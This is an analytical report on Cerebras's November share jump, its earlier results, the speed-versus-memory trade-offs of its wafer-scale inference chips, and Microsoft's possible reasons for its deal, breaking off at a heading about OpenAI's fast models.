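
On the evening of 12 November, investors learned that Cerebras had beaten forecasts for core revenue, made an adjusted profit where analysts expected a loss, raised its forecast for the year, and signed a deal with a large cloud company. The 17% rise combines their reactions to all of this news. The Microsoft deal might have added 12 percentage points and everything else five, or the other way round. Some of the news could have lowered the price while the rest raised it by more than 17%.

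Researchers who study share prices address this by averaging over many similar announcements, so unrelated news tends to cancel out. Cerebras has reported results only three times as a listed company. Its shares also move a lot on ordinary days. EconoTimes put the stock's average true range, a measure of how far the price typically moves in a day, at $11.04 at the end of November. That is 11% of the share price, so a 17% rise is large for Cerebras but not extraordinary.

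Journalists explained the rise in different ways. Reuters attributed it to the higher forecast and the surprise profit. International Business Times mentioned the Microsoft deal first. Wheatley thought investors liked the revenue growth and perhaps liked the progress toward profitability even more. These are informed guesses, since the journalists couldn't measure what investors were thinking.

The size of each surprise is a better guide to why the shares rose. The midpoint of Cerebras's new forecast for 2026 revenue was $950 million, 7% above the $887 million that analysts had expected, according to Reuters. The adjusted profit of $29.8 million was $68 million better than the expected loss of $38.4 million, though the interest Cerebras earned on its cash was larger than the entire profit. The forecast that revenue would triple in 2027 was not new. Investors couldn't calculate the value of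 the Microsoft deal because they didn't know its size.

The timing also gives a little evidence of how much the Microsoft deal contributed. The shares had already risen 12% by 4:12 p.m., when investors had Cerebras's written release, which mentioned only a deal with a "top three hyperscaler". Feldman named Microsoft on the call with analysts. Companies usually hold such calls later than 4:12, and if Cerebras did too, about two-thirds of the evening's rise came before investors heard the name. But they could have guessed it, because AWS was already a customer, which left Microsoft and Google as the obvious candidates. Some of the first 12 points may therefore also reflect the deal.

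Cerebras shares closed 17% higher on 1 December, which is evidence that a deal alone can move them this much. Cerebras published no results that day, and neither company disclosed the financial terms of the partnership, according to Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026). Investors may have responded more strongly to Nvidia because it is Cerebras's main competitor, but they were clearly willing to value a partnership highly without knowing its financial terms.

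Changes in analysts' forecasts would help separate the causes. If analysts mainly raised their forecasts for the next few months, that would point to hardware sales and margins. Higher forecasts for 2028 and beyond would fit a belief that Microsoft will become a large customer.

Short interest, the number of shares that investors have borrowed and sold, hoping to buy them back for less, would also be useful. At least one short seller has published allegations about Cerebras. When a share price jumps, short sellers often buy shares to limit their losses, which pushes the price up further even if nobody's opinion of the business has improved. A sharp drop in short interest in mid-November would suggest that this happened and could help explain why the gain faded. Reuters cited neither revised estimates nor short interest in its report on the jump.

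### Why the shares fell in June and August

Cerebras's revenue also grew fast in its two earlier reports as a listed company, and the shares fell both times.

| Report | Revenue growth from a year earlier | First reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June | 92% (GAAP) | Down about 10% in late trading |
| 12 August | 50% (core) | Down over 18% before the next day's opening |
| 12 November | 70% (core) | Up about 17% the next day |

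In June investors disliked the outlook for margins. Dina (2026), in *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites*, reported that Cerebras expected its core gross margin to fall from 46.5% to between 36% and 38% in the following quarter. Feldman blamed a shortage of data center space. Cerebras's revenue forecast for the year was well above the $824.8 million that analysts expected, but the shares still fell.

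In August, Reuters' *Cerebras slumps as mixed quarterly results test AI growth narrative* (2026) reported that Cerebras's hardware revenue was 23% lower than a year earlier and that its core gross margin had slipped. The margin was better than Cerebras had forecast in June but well below the first quarter's. Analysts at Morgan Stanley said the main question was whether Cerebras could build capacity quickly enough, and Citi and Mizuho lowered their price targets slightly. SiliconANGLE's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems' stock plunges, despite posting solid earnings and guidance* (2026) reported that the backlog had not grown.

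Cerebras's shares did not rise on its August results, although much of the news was good. SiliconANGLE reported that core revenue was $210 million, against a forecast of $201 million, and that the adjusted loss was 5 cents a share, against an expected 17 cents. (Reuters said revenue had missed estimates, but that is true only of GAAP revenue.) Cerebras also raised its forecast for the year. A revenue beat, a better adjusted result and a higher forecast therefore can't fully explain the jump in November.

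The margin outlook had improved by November. InTickers reports that Cerebras forecast a core gross margin of 47–49% for the fourth quarter, which would return it to about the level of early 2026. It also expected its core operations to nearly break even. Investors had complained about margins after both earlier reports, so the better outlook probably lifted the shares more than the size of the revenue beat did. Hardware sales had also improved, and Cerebras had a new hyperscaler customer.

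Expectations were much lower too. Before the August report, the shares traded 41% above the offer price, and investors had little patience for bad news. By 12 November the price had fallen more than 60% from that level, so many disappointed shareholders had presumably sold already.

First reactions to Cerebras's results have not been reliable. On 17 August, five days after the second-quarter report, the shares rose about 17% to around $256, according to SentiSense's *Cerebras Shares Surge Up to 17% on OpenAI Partnership* (2026). That reversed nearly all of the fall that had followed the report. There were no new results that day, and two outlets gave largely different explanations for the rise. SentiSense attributed it to a new view of Cerebras's business with OpenAI. Benzinga's *Cerebras Systems Stock Surges Monday* (2026) pointed to the company's comments on demand in 2027 and to filings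 showing that hedge funds had bought the shares, including Tiger Global Management, which disclosed a stake of almost 3 million shares valued at $663 million.

### A nervous week for AI shares

Investors were already worried that technology companies were spending too much on AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in the same week as Cerebras's report, and Reuters wrote that his resignation had added to investors' anxiety. Nvidia's finance chief temporarily replaced him.

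Nvidia's shares fell 4.34% on 12 November, while AMD and Broadcom, which also sell AI chips, rose more than 5%, according to headlines carried alongside 每日经济新闻's *AI芯片公司Cerebras大涨超18%* (2026). Some investors may have expected the change to benefit Nvidia's competitors, though apparently not Cerebras, whose shares fell about 4% that day.

Huang's resignation is also unlikely to explain the jump directly. Investors knew about it before Cerebras published its results, so the $97.75 closing price should already have reflected it. The resignation may still have made them more relieved to see a strong report from an AI company.

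Cerebras's shares had been recovering before the report. EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026) calculated that they rose 12.7% between 6 and 11 November, after reaching their lowest point since the listing. Nvidia's shares fell 6.9% over the same days. Some investors had evidently started buying Cerebras again before they knew about the profit or the Microsoft deal.

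### What a $4 billion rise implies

Reuters calculated that the 17% rise would add nearly $4 billion to Cerebras's market value if it lasted. That implies a market value of about $23 billion before the rise. Cerebras expects revenue of about $2.85 billion in 2027, so investors were valuing the company at roughly eight times that revenue before the rise and about nine and a half times after it.

If investors had still valued Cerebras at eight times its expected 2027 revenue, they would have needed to expect nearly $500 million more revenue that year to justify the higher share price. But Cerebras had raised its 2027 forecast by less than half that amount since August. Investors might have expected Microsoft to bring in more than Cerebras was forecasting, but it is more likely that they became more confident in the existing forecast.

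A small change in investors' confidence can move the share price a lot, even if the revenue forecast stays the same. As a hypothetical example, suppose investors thought Cerebras would be worth $40 billion if it met its 2027 forecast and $10 billion if it fell far short. A market value of $23 billion would then imply a 43% chance of meeting the forecast. Raising that chance to 57% would raise the value to $27 billion.

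Investors had been far more optimistic in the summer. SentiSense put the company's market value at around $60 billion on 17 August, about 23 times the 2027 revenue that Cerebras was then forecasting. Cerebras never lowered its forecasts, so most of the later fall in the share price came from investors paying less for each dollar of expected revenue.

These market values also leave out shares that Cerebras has promised but not yet issued. At the 12 November price, the shares covered by OpenAI's warrant would have been worth up to about $3.3 billion.

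By another common measure, Cerebras was still expensive at the start of December. Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026) reported that its shares cost 53 times the profit that analysts expected over the next 12 months, compared with 25 times for AMD and just under 10 times for Nvidia. At Cerebras's share price, that implies an expected profit of roughly $2 a share over those 12 months, while its core profit in the third quarter was 12 cents a share.

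The 13 analysts who covered Cerebras still rated it a "buy" on average, and their median price target was $207, more than twice the closing price on 30 November. In August the median target had been about $300, judging by the 15% gain that Reuters said it implied. Analysts had since cut their targets by about 31%, while the share price had fallen 62%. Their targets seem to have followed the price down slowly, so a high target in December is weak evidence of how much they valued the Microsoft deal.

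## Why are Cerebras's chips fast, and what do they give up?

Cerebras's revenue forecasts depend on customers continuing to pay for fast inference. Its chips are fast because their memory and processors are on the same piece of silicon, so the processors can read the memory thousands of times faster than a GPU can read the separate memory chips beside it. But this kind of memory takes up a lot of room, so each wafer-sized chip holds little data. A large model needs many of these chips, and they serve fewer people at once than GPUs of the same cost would.

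### Prefill and decode

A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are arranged in layers. A computer processes each token by passing it through every layer in order.

Inference starts with prefill, in which the computer reads the prompt. It has all the prompt's tokens, so it can process them together, loading a group of weights once and applying them to thousands of tokens. The time this takes depends mainly on how quickly the chip can calculate. Prefill also produces the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for every token so far, which saves the computer from recalculating them.

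Decode is writing the answer. For each new token, the computer:

1. reads the model's weights from memory, one layer after another, together with the key-value cache;
2. uses them to calculate the token;
3. adds the token's own results to the cache and starts again.

During decode, a model generates one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. A computer serving a single user therefore has to read billions of weights for every token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) estimates that it does only one or two calculations per byte of data. A modern GPU could do hundreds in the time it takes to read that byte, so most of its processing power goes unused.

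### The speed limit for one user

The time it takes to read the weights sets a limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second. A "dense" model uses all of its weights for every token, so the chip has to read all of them each time. For a model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each, that is 140 GB per token. Nvidia's B200 reads 8 terabytes (8,000 GB) a second, so it can generate at most about 57 tokens a second for one user.

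Reading the cache lowers the limit further. Patel and Singh calculate that Llama 3 70B, a Meta model of this size, needs a 43 GB cache for a conversation of 128,000 tokens. That would reduce the limit to about 44 tokens a second.

The limit of 57 applies to one GPU running the model in the simplest way, and GPU operators have several ways to exceed it. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 raises the limit to 229. Splitting the model across several GPUs lets them read their parts at the same time. Some services also use a small model to predict several tokens ahead, which the large model can then check in one pass.

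Cerebras's WSE-3 uses SRAM, a fast type of memory built into the processor. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), a technical study from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that SRAM fills half of the wafer's area. It holds 44 GB, and the chip can read it at 21 petabytes (21 million GB) a second, over 2,600 times the B200's rate.

The 140 GB model needs four of these wafers, which is how many Cerebras used for Llama 3 70B. Each wafer holds a quarter of the layers, and every token passes through all four in turn. Reading all the weights takes about 6.7 microseconds (millionths of a second), so memory limits the speed to about 150,000 tokens a second. Adding wafers would not raise this limit for a single user, because only one wafer works on that user's token at a time.

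### What slows a wafer down

Cerebras's real speeds are far below 150,000 tokens a second. In 2024 the company reported about 2,100 tokens a second for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, or 1.4% of the memory limit. Xie and colleagues note that Cerebras has since dropped the model from its service, but the result is still the closest real test of this example. It implies that something other than memory limits the wafers' speed.

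The table estimates how long each part of the work takes for one token of the 70-billion-parameter model on four WSE-3 wafers.

| Work | Time per token (microseconds) | Speed limit from this alone (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | 6.7 | 150,000 |
| Calculating | 9 | 110,000 |
| Passing results between wafers | 20 | 50,000 |
| Combining results within each wafer | about 190 | about 5,200 |

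Cerebras advertises 125 petaflops for the WSE-3, or 125 quadrillion calculations a second. Xie and colleagues explain that this assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight calculations because they involve zeros. Without that assumption, the figure is 15.6 petaflops. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 billion calculations per token, which take 9 microseconds at that rate. Calculating therefore takes slightly longer than reading the weights, whereas on a GPU reading the weights takes longer.

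The next row assumes that each move between CS-3 machines takes 5 microseconds, including the return to the first wafer to start the next token. The total delay grows with the size of the model. With 20 wafers it would be 100 microseconds, which alone would limit the speed to 10,000 tokens a second.

The last row is the largest and the least certain. Within each layer, many processors calculate parts of a result, and the wafer must combine those parts before it can continue. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model that assumes three of these exchanges per layer, each taking at least 0.8 microseconds on a wafer-scale chip. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so its 240 exchanges would take at least 190 microseconds. The modeled wafer was hypothetical and smaller than Cerebras's, so the real delay could be quite different.

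Together the estimates come to roughly 4,500 tokens a second, about twice what Cerebras reported in 2024. They suggest that a wafer reads memory so fast that very short delays elsewhere limit its speed. Davies and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for chips in general. In their model, two to four times the bandwidth of current GPUs makes decode much faster, but further increases help less and less.

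*WaferLLM* (2025) supports this with an experiment on real hardware. It compares software written for the WSE-2, Cerebras's previous chip, with a common inference program on Nvidia's A100, which comes from the same generation of TSMC's manufacturing. The WSE-2 was 606 times faster at multiplying a matrix by a vector, the main calculation in decode, but only 38 times faster at decode as a whole. It was 22 times more energy-efficient at the multiplication, but only 1.7 times at decode as a whole. The paper attributes these smaller gains to limitations in Cerebras's software and hardware and in the design of existing models. Both chips are now old, so the exact ratios are a poor guide to current machines.

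### How fast are the machines now?

In May 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured Cerebras's service at 981 tokens a second on Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026). That was 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest cloud provider, which used GPUs, and 23 times as fast as the median provider. Those ratios imply speeds of about 146 and 43 tokens a second.

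Kimi K2.6 is over 14 times the size of the 70-billion-parameter example, but it is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its weights for each token. This greatly reduces the data the chip has to read, but the memory still has to hold all the weights, because any of them might be needed for the next token.

| Model | Tokens per second for one user | Who reported the speed |
|---|---|---|
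| Kimi K2.6 | 981 | Artificial Analysis, May 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI | 750 | Cerebras, August 2026 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, on the new CS-4 | over 4,400 | Cerebras, August 2026 |

Cerebras bases its claim to be "up to 30 times" faster than GPUs on the last result, which comes from a press release carried by AI Infra Summit (2026). The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* points out that the claim is based on one model and that Cerebras doesn't name the GPU systems in the comparison. If the ratio is 30, those systems ran at about 147 tokens a second. In the independent test on Kimi K2.6, the same Cerebras result was either 6.7 or 23 times faster, depending on the competitor.

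Part of the gap comes from how companies choose to run GPUs. Davies and colleagues calculate that eight GPU-like chips could generate 486 tokens a second for a single user of Llama 3 70B, and that 128 could generate about 2,100. Few operators would devote so many chips to one person. Most process many users' requests together, which makes each answer slower but produces far more tokens in total.

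### Little memory, fewer users

Each WSE-3 holds 44 GB, while Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPU has 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. In the 70-billion-parameter example, four wafers hold 176 GB, which leaves 36 GB for users' caches after the weights are loaded. By Patel and Singh's figures, that is enough for about 27 conversations of 4,000 tokens, but not for one of 128,000. Eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs would have room for about 50 of the longer conversations.

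Some newer models need much less space for the cache. Patel and Singh report that a method introduced by the Chinese developer DeepSeek cuts it to about a tenth of its traditional size. Cerebras also gives each CS-3 a companion computer with 6 terabytes of ordinary memory for storing caches, but moving a cache from there to the wafer takes time.

The wafer's connection to the outside is slow. Xie and colleagues put it at 150 GB a second, compared with 900 GB a second for the links between Blackwell GPUs. Cerebras can't easily add more connections, because it prints the same pattern 84 times across the wafer and every copy has to match its neighbors. Adding connections at the edge would also add them in the middle, where they would take space from the processors and connect to nothing.

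Cerebras therefore puts whole layers of a model on each wafer and sends only small intermediate results between wafers. To keep 16 wafers busy, it needs about 16 groups of requests in progress at once, and each group needs its own cache in the same scarce memory.

Large models need many wafers. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, a second SemiAnalysis study (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026), estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, needs about 20 wafers to handle prompts of up to a million tokens, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. It puts the cost at over $20 million and the power at 1 megawatt. That power figure is consistent with 40 wafers in the older CS-3, but 40 in the CS-4 would need closer to 1.7 megawatts.

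AI coding tools often send long prompts. For their May study, Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from these tools and found a median length of 96,300 tokens. Nearly half were longer than 128,000 tokens, the limit on Cerebras's public service at the time. The share would probably be lower among ordinary chatbot users, but programmers are among the customers Cerebras most wants. In August the analysts expected OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras to 256,000 tokens, a quarter of the model's full capacity, to save memory.

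Xie and colleagues estimated that 24 of Cerebras's CS-3s cost about as much as five racks of Nvidia's GB300. The CS-3s would have about 1 terabyte of fast memory in total, and the Nvidia racks about 100 terabytes. The Nvidia racks could therefore serve many more people, though each person would wait longer for an answer.

A wafer's efficiency depends on the speed the customer wants. Davies and colleagues found that at very high speeds, with a small model and short prompts, their hypothetical wafer produced at least ten times as many tokens per watt as GPU-like chips. At low speeds, it was nearly ten times less cost-effective. All four researchers worked for Nvidia, which has an interest in the comparison. But their result agrees with the analysis by Xie and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about the wafer.

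### Power, cooling and the price of a token

The WSE-3 uses about 25 kilowatts, all of which turns into heat on a piece of silicon about 21.5 centimeters across. Air cannot remove heat that concentrated, so Cerebras cools the wafer with water through a custom copper plate. The silicon and the circuit board beneath it expand by different amounts, which could crack an ordinary chip package, so Cerebras had to design its own connector.

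Cerebras's machines are also harder to cool. Xie and colleagues report that a CS-3 needs nearly three times as much water per kilowatt as Nvidia's GB200 racks. At Cerebras's site in Oklahoma City, the water reaches the machines at about 21°C, while Nvidia's racks accept water at up to 45°C. Operators can often cool water to 45°C using outside air alone, but to make it colder they have to run chillers, which add to the cost of the building and use more electricity.

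The same study estimates that the parts for one CS-3 and its companion computer cost about $450,000, of which the silicon wafer accounts for only about $20,000. Much of the rest goes to custom power and cooling equipment and to adapting the circuits to avoid the flaws in each batch of wafers.

Cerebras promises "better economics" from its latest machines, but its launch announcement gives no cost per token. As a rough estimate, if the $20 million system for DeepSeek V4 Pro lasted five years and constantly served 256 users at 1,000 tokens a second each, the hardware would cost about 50 cents per million tokens. With a tenth as many users, it would cost about $5. A customer such as Microsoft would therefore need steady demand for fast answers to keep the cost per token down. These figures leave out power, buildings and profit, and assume the wafers spend no time processing prompts.

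### Splitting the work between chips

Prefill makes poor use of a wafer because it needs a lot of calculation and relatively little memory bandwidth. Xie and colleagues note that a single GPU working with 4-bit numbers can calculate nearly as fast as a whole WSE-3 working with 16-bit numbers. The lower precision makes the GPU's task easier, but many companies now run their models at that precision.

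Disaggregated inference runs prefill on other chips. In the system that Cerebras (2026) announced with AWS in March, Amazon's Trainium chips process the prompt and build the key-value cache. They send the cache over a network to a Cerebras machine, which generates the answer. A similar system pairs Cerebras wafers with AMD's Helios GPU racks. AMD (2026) said in July that Cerebras would install Helios in its own data centers and offer the combined system first through its cloud. Cerebras expected the combined system to be in production in the fourth quarter of 2026.

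The transfer usually adds only a small delay. Sending the 43 GB cache from the earlier example to four CS-3s would take about 70 milliseconds if all their connections ran at full speed. Compressed caches would take less time.

Cerebras says that splitting the work can increase throughput, the number of tokens a system produces in a given time, by up to five times. That is plausible for long prompts. If a wafer spends 80% of its time on prefill, moving that work elsewhere lets it write five times as many tokens. If it spends half its time on prefill, it can write twice as many. Customers whose users ask short questions and want long answers would gain much less.

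The evidence for the fivefold figure is weak so far. The companies modeled the result rather than measuring it, according to a footnote to AMD's announcement. They used one model, Kimi K2.6, and the baseline was the tokens per second per kilowatt of a system made up only of Cerebras wafers. The figure doesn't mean five times the output of a GPU system, or five times the speed for each user. Cerebras' *The GPU Is Being Split in Half* (2026) gives the same number for the AWS version as an expectation.

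Splitting the work also has drawbacks. The operator sets the ratio of prefill chips to wafers when it buys them, but usage may change over the five or more years the machines last. GPUs can switch between the two stages. Cerebras recommends the split for "large, stable workloads" and says that using wafers for both stages is still ideal for most customers, who run a mix of workloads. *Inside Disaggregated Architecture Serving LLM Inference*, QCon SF's summary of a talk by Cerebras, adds that the split turns inference into a problem of coordinating many machines.

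In August Cerebras said an advantage of its wafers was that they don't need HBM, which is in short supply. But the chips it now wants to pair them with do use HBM, so the combined system partly depends on it.

Even with prefill moved elsewhere, the wafers' memory still has to hold the model's weights and the caches of every user whose answer they are generating. Xie and colleagues describe a further split that would help, in which HBM-based chips keep the caches and do the calculations that use them, while the wafers do the rest. Cerebras says it supports this. The two kinds of chip would have to exchange data at every layer, so network delays would matter much more.

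### What changes with CS-4

Cerebras announced the CS-4 in August 2026 and said that shipments would begin that quarter. It calls the chip inside the WSE-3 Turbo, but the silicon appears to be the same as the existing chip's. According to The Next Web, the technology site The Register concluded that Cerebras had raised the clock speed from about 1.4 to 2.8 gigahertz.

| For each wafer | CS-3 | CS-4 |
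|---|---|---|
| Memory | 44 GB | 44 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 21 PB/s | 43 PB/s |
| Connection to other machines | 150 GB/s | 300 GB/s |
| Delay between wafers | 5 microseconds | 2–3 microseconds |
| Power | about 25 kW | about 42–54 kW |

The CS-4's power consumption is uncertain. Xie and colleagues estimate 125–135 kilowatts for a rack of three wafers, or 42–45 kilowatts per wafer. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) infers about 54 kilowatts per wafer from Cerebras's statement that the new wafer receives twice as much power.

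The CS-4 should be up to twice as fast for a single user. Xie and colleagues expect nearly 4,000 tokens a second on the largest models, up from 2,000 on the CS-3. That looks optimistic, since the speeds reported for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the CS-3 era were both below 1,000. Xie and colleagues also think each wafer will cost about the same to build as before, because the new design has half as many components. If so, the hardware cost per token could fall by nearly half.

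Cerebras (2026) also claims up to ten times the throughput per watt of the CS-3, citing internal tests and projections. The chip can't account for that, because its speed and power use have both roughly doubled. Xie and colleagues expect "at best a slight improvement" in performance per watt. Most of the claimed gain presumably comes from disaggregated inference.

Another projection is that the CS-4 could run models of over 10 trillion parameters at more than 1,000 tokens a second. The shorter delay between wafers makes this conceivable. At 4 bits per weight, such a model would need at least 114 wafers to hold its weights, and passing each token through them would take about 230 microseconds, well within the millisecond available. But at roughly $500,000 a wafer, holding the weights alone would cost about $57 million, and users' caches would require more wafers.

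The CS-4 doesn't ease the shortage of memory on each wafer, and newer manufacturing won't help much. Cerebras more than doubled its SRAM between its first and second chips, from 18 to 40 GB, but added only 4 GB in the third. SRAM has almost stopped shrinking even as other circuits get smaller, so Cerebras can fit more of it onto a wafer only by removing processors.

Cerebras plans to introduce a new wafer in the CS-5 in 2027. Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) sets a target of up to 10,000 tokens a second on smaller models and 5,000 on the largest. The CS-6 would stack DRAM, the denser memory used in ordinary computers, on top of the wafer, which Cerebras says could make systems about ten times smaller. Xie and colleagues doubt that this stacking can happen soon, because bonding two whole wafers causes difficult heat and mechanical stress problems. Cerebras has given no date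 for the CS-6. Customers who sign up now can expect about 44 GB of memory per wafer at least until the CS-5 arrives.

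## Why would Microsoft want Cerebras's chips?

Microsoft appears to have given no public reason for the deal. Feldman has spoken only about customers in general, saying that expensive GPUs and long waits for them help Cerebras sell hardware. Outsiders have to infer Microsoft's motives from its other chip purchases, its products and its rivals. The most convincing motive is speed, because Cerebras's chips can answer a single user much faster than the other chips Microsoft is known to use.

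### Microsoft's computing supply

Microsoft spends far more on computing than Cerebras could supply. Azure brought in $33.2 billion from July to September 2026, 48% more than a year earlier (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Microsoft's capital spending in those three months was $45.2 billion. Chief financial officer Amy Hood said that about three-quarters of this went on short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and general-purpose processors, or CPUs (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*). That is about $34 billion, or 12 times the revenue Cerebras expects in all of 2027. Microsoft expected to spend over $50 billion in the next quarter.

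Much of the equipment comes from Nvidia. By October 2025 Microsoft had installed what it called the first large cluster of Nvidia's GB300 systems, according to a summary published with *Microsoft Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. AMD is a newer supplier, and its July 2026 agreement with Microsoft covers AMD's GPUs, CPUs and software. *AMD Scores Major Azure AI Win With New Microsoft Infrastructure Deal* (Sweezy, 2026) reported that Microsoft would use them for large-scale inference.

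Microsoft also designs its own inference chips, called Maia. It began installing the Maia 200 in Iowa in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026). On 12 October, in the same month that it signed with Cerebras, Microsoft said publicly that Maia would become the main hardware for running AI in its own products. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026) reported that the rollout would start in 2027, when the Maia 300 is due, and that the chips would eventually draw several gigawatts of power.

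Microsoft also rents computing. In 2025 it signed multiyear contracts with specialist cloud companies, including Nebius and IREN, so renting machines from Cerebras would not be a new kind of arrangement. Such deals can be delicate. *Microsoft didn't walk away from a $3 billion cloud deal* (Okemwa, 2026) reported in June that Oracle had denied claims that a deal with Microsoft had collapsed over security and compliance.

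### More capacity while GPUs are scarce

Microsoft has been short of computing capacity for some time. In October 2025 its executives expected the shortage to last until at least June 2026, according to *Microsoft Q1 FY'26 earnings* (Foley, 2025). The company opened 88 data centers in the year to June 2026, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers. In the last three months of that year it added a gigawatt of capacity, bringing its total to twice what it had been two years earlier.

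It is harder to tell whether the shortage had ended by October 2026, when Microsoft signed with Cerebras. Azure's 48% growth shows strong demand, but Microsoft must have added a lot of capacity to achieve it. Its capital spending was also below its forecast of more than $50 billion. Equipment or buildings may have been late, or Microsoft may have needed less than it planned.

Microsoft's contracted backlog is also an ambiguous sign. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results put it at $677 billion at the end of September, up 73%, or about $286 billion, in a year. But OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and if that contract still stands in full, it could account for most of the increase.

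Even if Microsoft is still short of computing capacity, Cerebras can't help much. The 40 megawatts that Cerebras is leasing in Alabama are 4% of what Microsoft added in one quarter. Cerebras's wafers also serve fewer people than GPUs of the same cost, so a company that only wanted to answer more requests would do better with GPUs, if it could get them.

Buying Cerebras machines would help Microsoft if it had buildings with power but too few chips. Cerebras's wafers don't need high-bandwidth memory, and Hood mentioned higher memory and storage costs as part of Microsoft's spending. If Microsoft lacked buildings, it would have to rent machines that Cerebras houses, and Cerebras is also short of space.

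Wheatley suggests that customers other than OpenAI may not wait long for Cerebras's machines, because OpenAI accounts for so much of the backlog. That could be true of buyers with their own data centers, but it is less likely for rental customers, who compete with OpenAI for the same data center space.

### Faster answers for coding assistants and agents

In a technical post about the Maia 200, Microsoft's engineers argue that different AI services need different hardware. Interactive assistants need quick responses, they write, while jobs such as summarizing large batches of documents need high output at low cost. They conclude that companies need "a portfolio approach" to infrastructure. Cerebras's chips would fit into such a portfolio as specialized hardware for services that need quick responses.

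Microsoft's own chip, the Maia 200, has 216 GB of high-bandwidth memory and reads it at 7 terabytes a second, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Announces its Maia 200 AI Accelerator for Datacenters*. That is slightly slower than Nvidia's B200, and Cerebras's WSE-3 reads its memory 3,000 times faster than the Maia 200. A single Maia 200 running the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example could generate at most 50 tokens a second for one user. Microsoft can raise that limit in the same ways as GPU operators, but Cerebras is still several times faster than GPU services in independent tests.

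Microsoft also has products that could benefit from the chips' speed. It owns GitHub, whose coding assistant can act as an agent, working through the many steps of a programming task on its own. In October, chief executive Satya Nadella said customers' use of credits, the units in which they pay for such features, had more than doubled (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Daily use of Microsoft's Copilot assistant rose nearly 50% in the quarter, according to 陆.

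The benefit to a programmer depends on how much of the wait comes from the model. Suppose an agent writes 50,000 tokens while fixing a bug and spends three minutes running tests. At 150 tokens a second, the job takes about eight and a half minutes. At 1,000 tokens a second, it takes just under four. A model that is almost seven times faster therefore finishes the job only about twice as fast. If the agent works overnight, the difference hardly matters.

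Charging by use makes a fast service easier to sell. Under a flat monthly subscription, Microsoft would have to absorb the extra cost of running the model on wafers. With credits, it could charge more for fast answers and let customers decide which tasks are worth the higher price. This plan is plausible, but Microsoft hasn't announced it.

Microsoft's own Maia 300 chip is the main reason to doubt that Microsoft needs Cerebras for speed. Reuters' *Microsoft Plans Huge Deployment Of Its Own AI Chips* (2026) describes it as a chip for coding and complex business tasks, the same uses Cerebras is targeting. Maia 300 also supports disaggregated inference. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) explains that Maia 300 machines can pass the key-value cache from prefill to decode over a single Ethernet network.

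But Microsoft has mostly promoted the Maia 300's efficiency. It says the chip will do 40% more AI work than leading systems with the same electricity, though InfoQ reports that some engineers have questioned this kind of claim. A new rack will hold 96 chips and handle up to seven times the work of the old one, according to The Straits Times. A rack can do that by serving more people at once, without answering any one person faster. So Microsoft could reasonably use Maia for most requests and Cerebras for a small number of urgent ones. It might also see Cerebras as a stopgap until the Maia 300 is ready, in which case the contract could be short.

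### Matching Amazon and Oracle

Microsoft may want Cerebras's chips to avoid losing customers to its competitors. AWS plans to offer Cerebras inference in early 2027, and Oracle plans to do so that summer. A business that wanted the fastest service could then get it from them, and might move other work there too. The timing fits this explanation, since Microsoft signed its deal in October, the same month Oracle announced its own.

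There is little other evidence for this motive. Neither rival had started selling its Cerebras service when Microsoft signed, so Microsoft had no lost sales to react to. Its customers could already buy Cerebras's service through Microsoft Marketplace. A company that wanted to reassure customers that it could match AWS would also normally tell them about the deal. Microsoft might still do so when it has a service to sell, so a launch in early 2027 would make this motive more believable.

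### Bargaining power with Nvidia

Large buyers often support a second supplier to get better terms from the first. If Microsoft spent a hypothetical $20 billion a quarter on Nvidia's products, a 1% discount would save it $200 million a quarter, which could pay for a sizeable contract with Cerebras.

Nvidia would offer a discount only if Microsoft could credibly move a lot of work elsewhere. Cerebras is too small to take that much work, and it has already promised much of its future capacity to OpenAI. AMD's GPUs and several gigawatts of Microsoft's own Maia chips are much stronger threats, and Microsoft had both before it signed with Cerebras. A shortage of GPUs also weakens any threat, because Nvidia can sell other customers whatever Microsoft doesn't buy.

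Microsoft may prefer many suppliers. On 18 November, Microsoft (2026) and Intel announced that they were expanding their collaboration under a long-term agreement. A small contract with Cerebras would let Microsoft's engineers learn how wafer-scale machines perform on its own workloads, which would be useful even if the contract never changed what Nvidia charges.

### Could Azure sell OpenAI's fast models?

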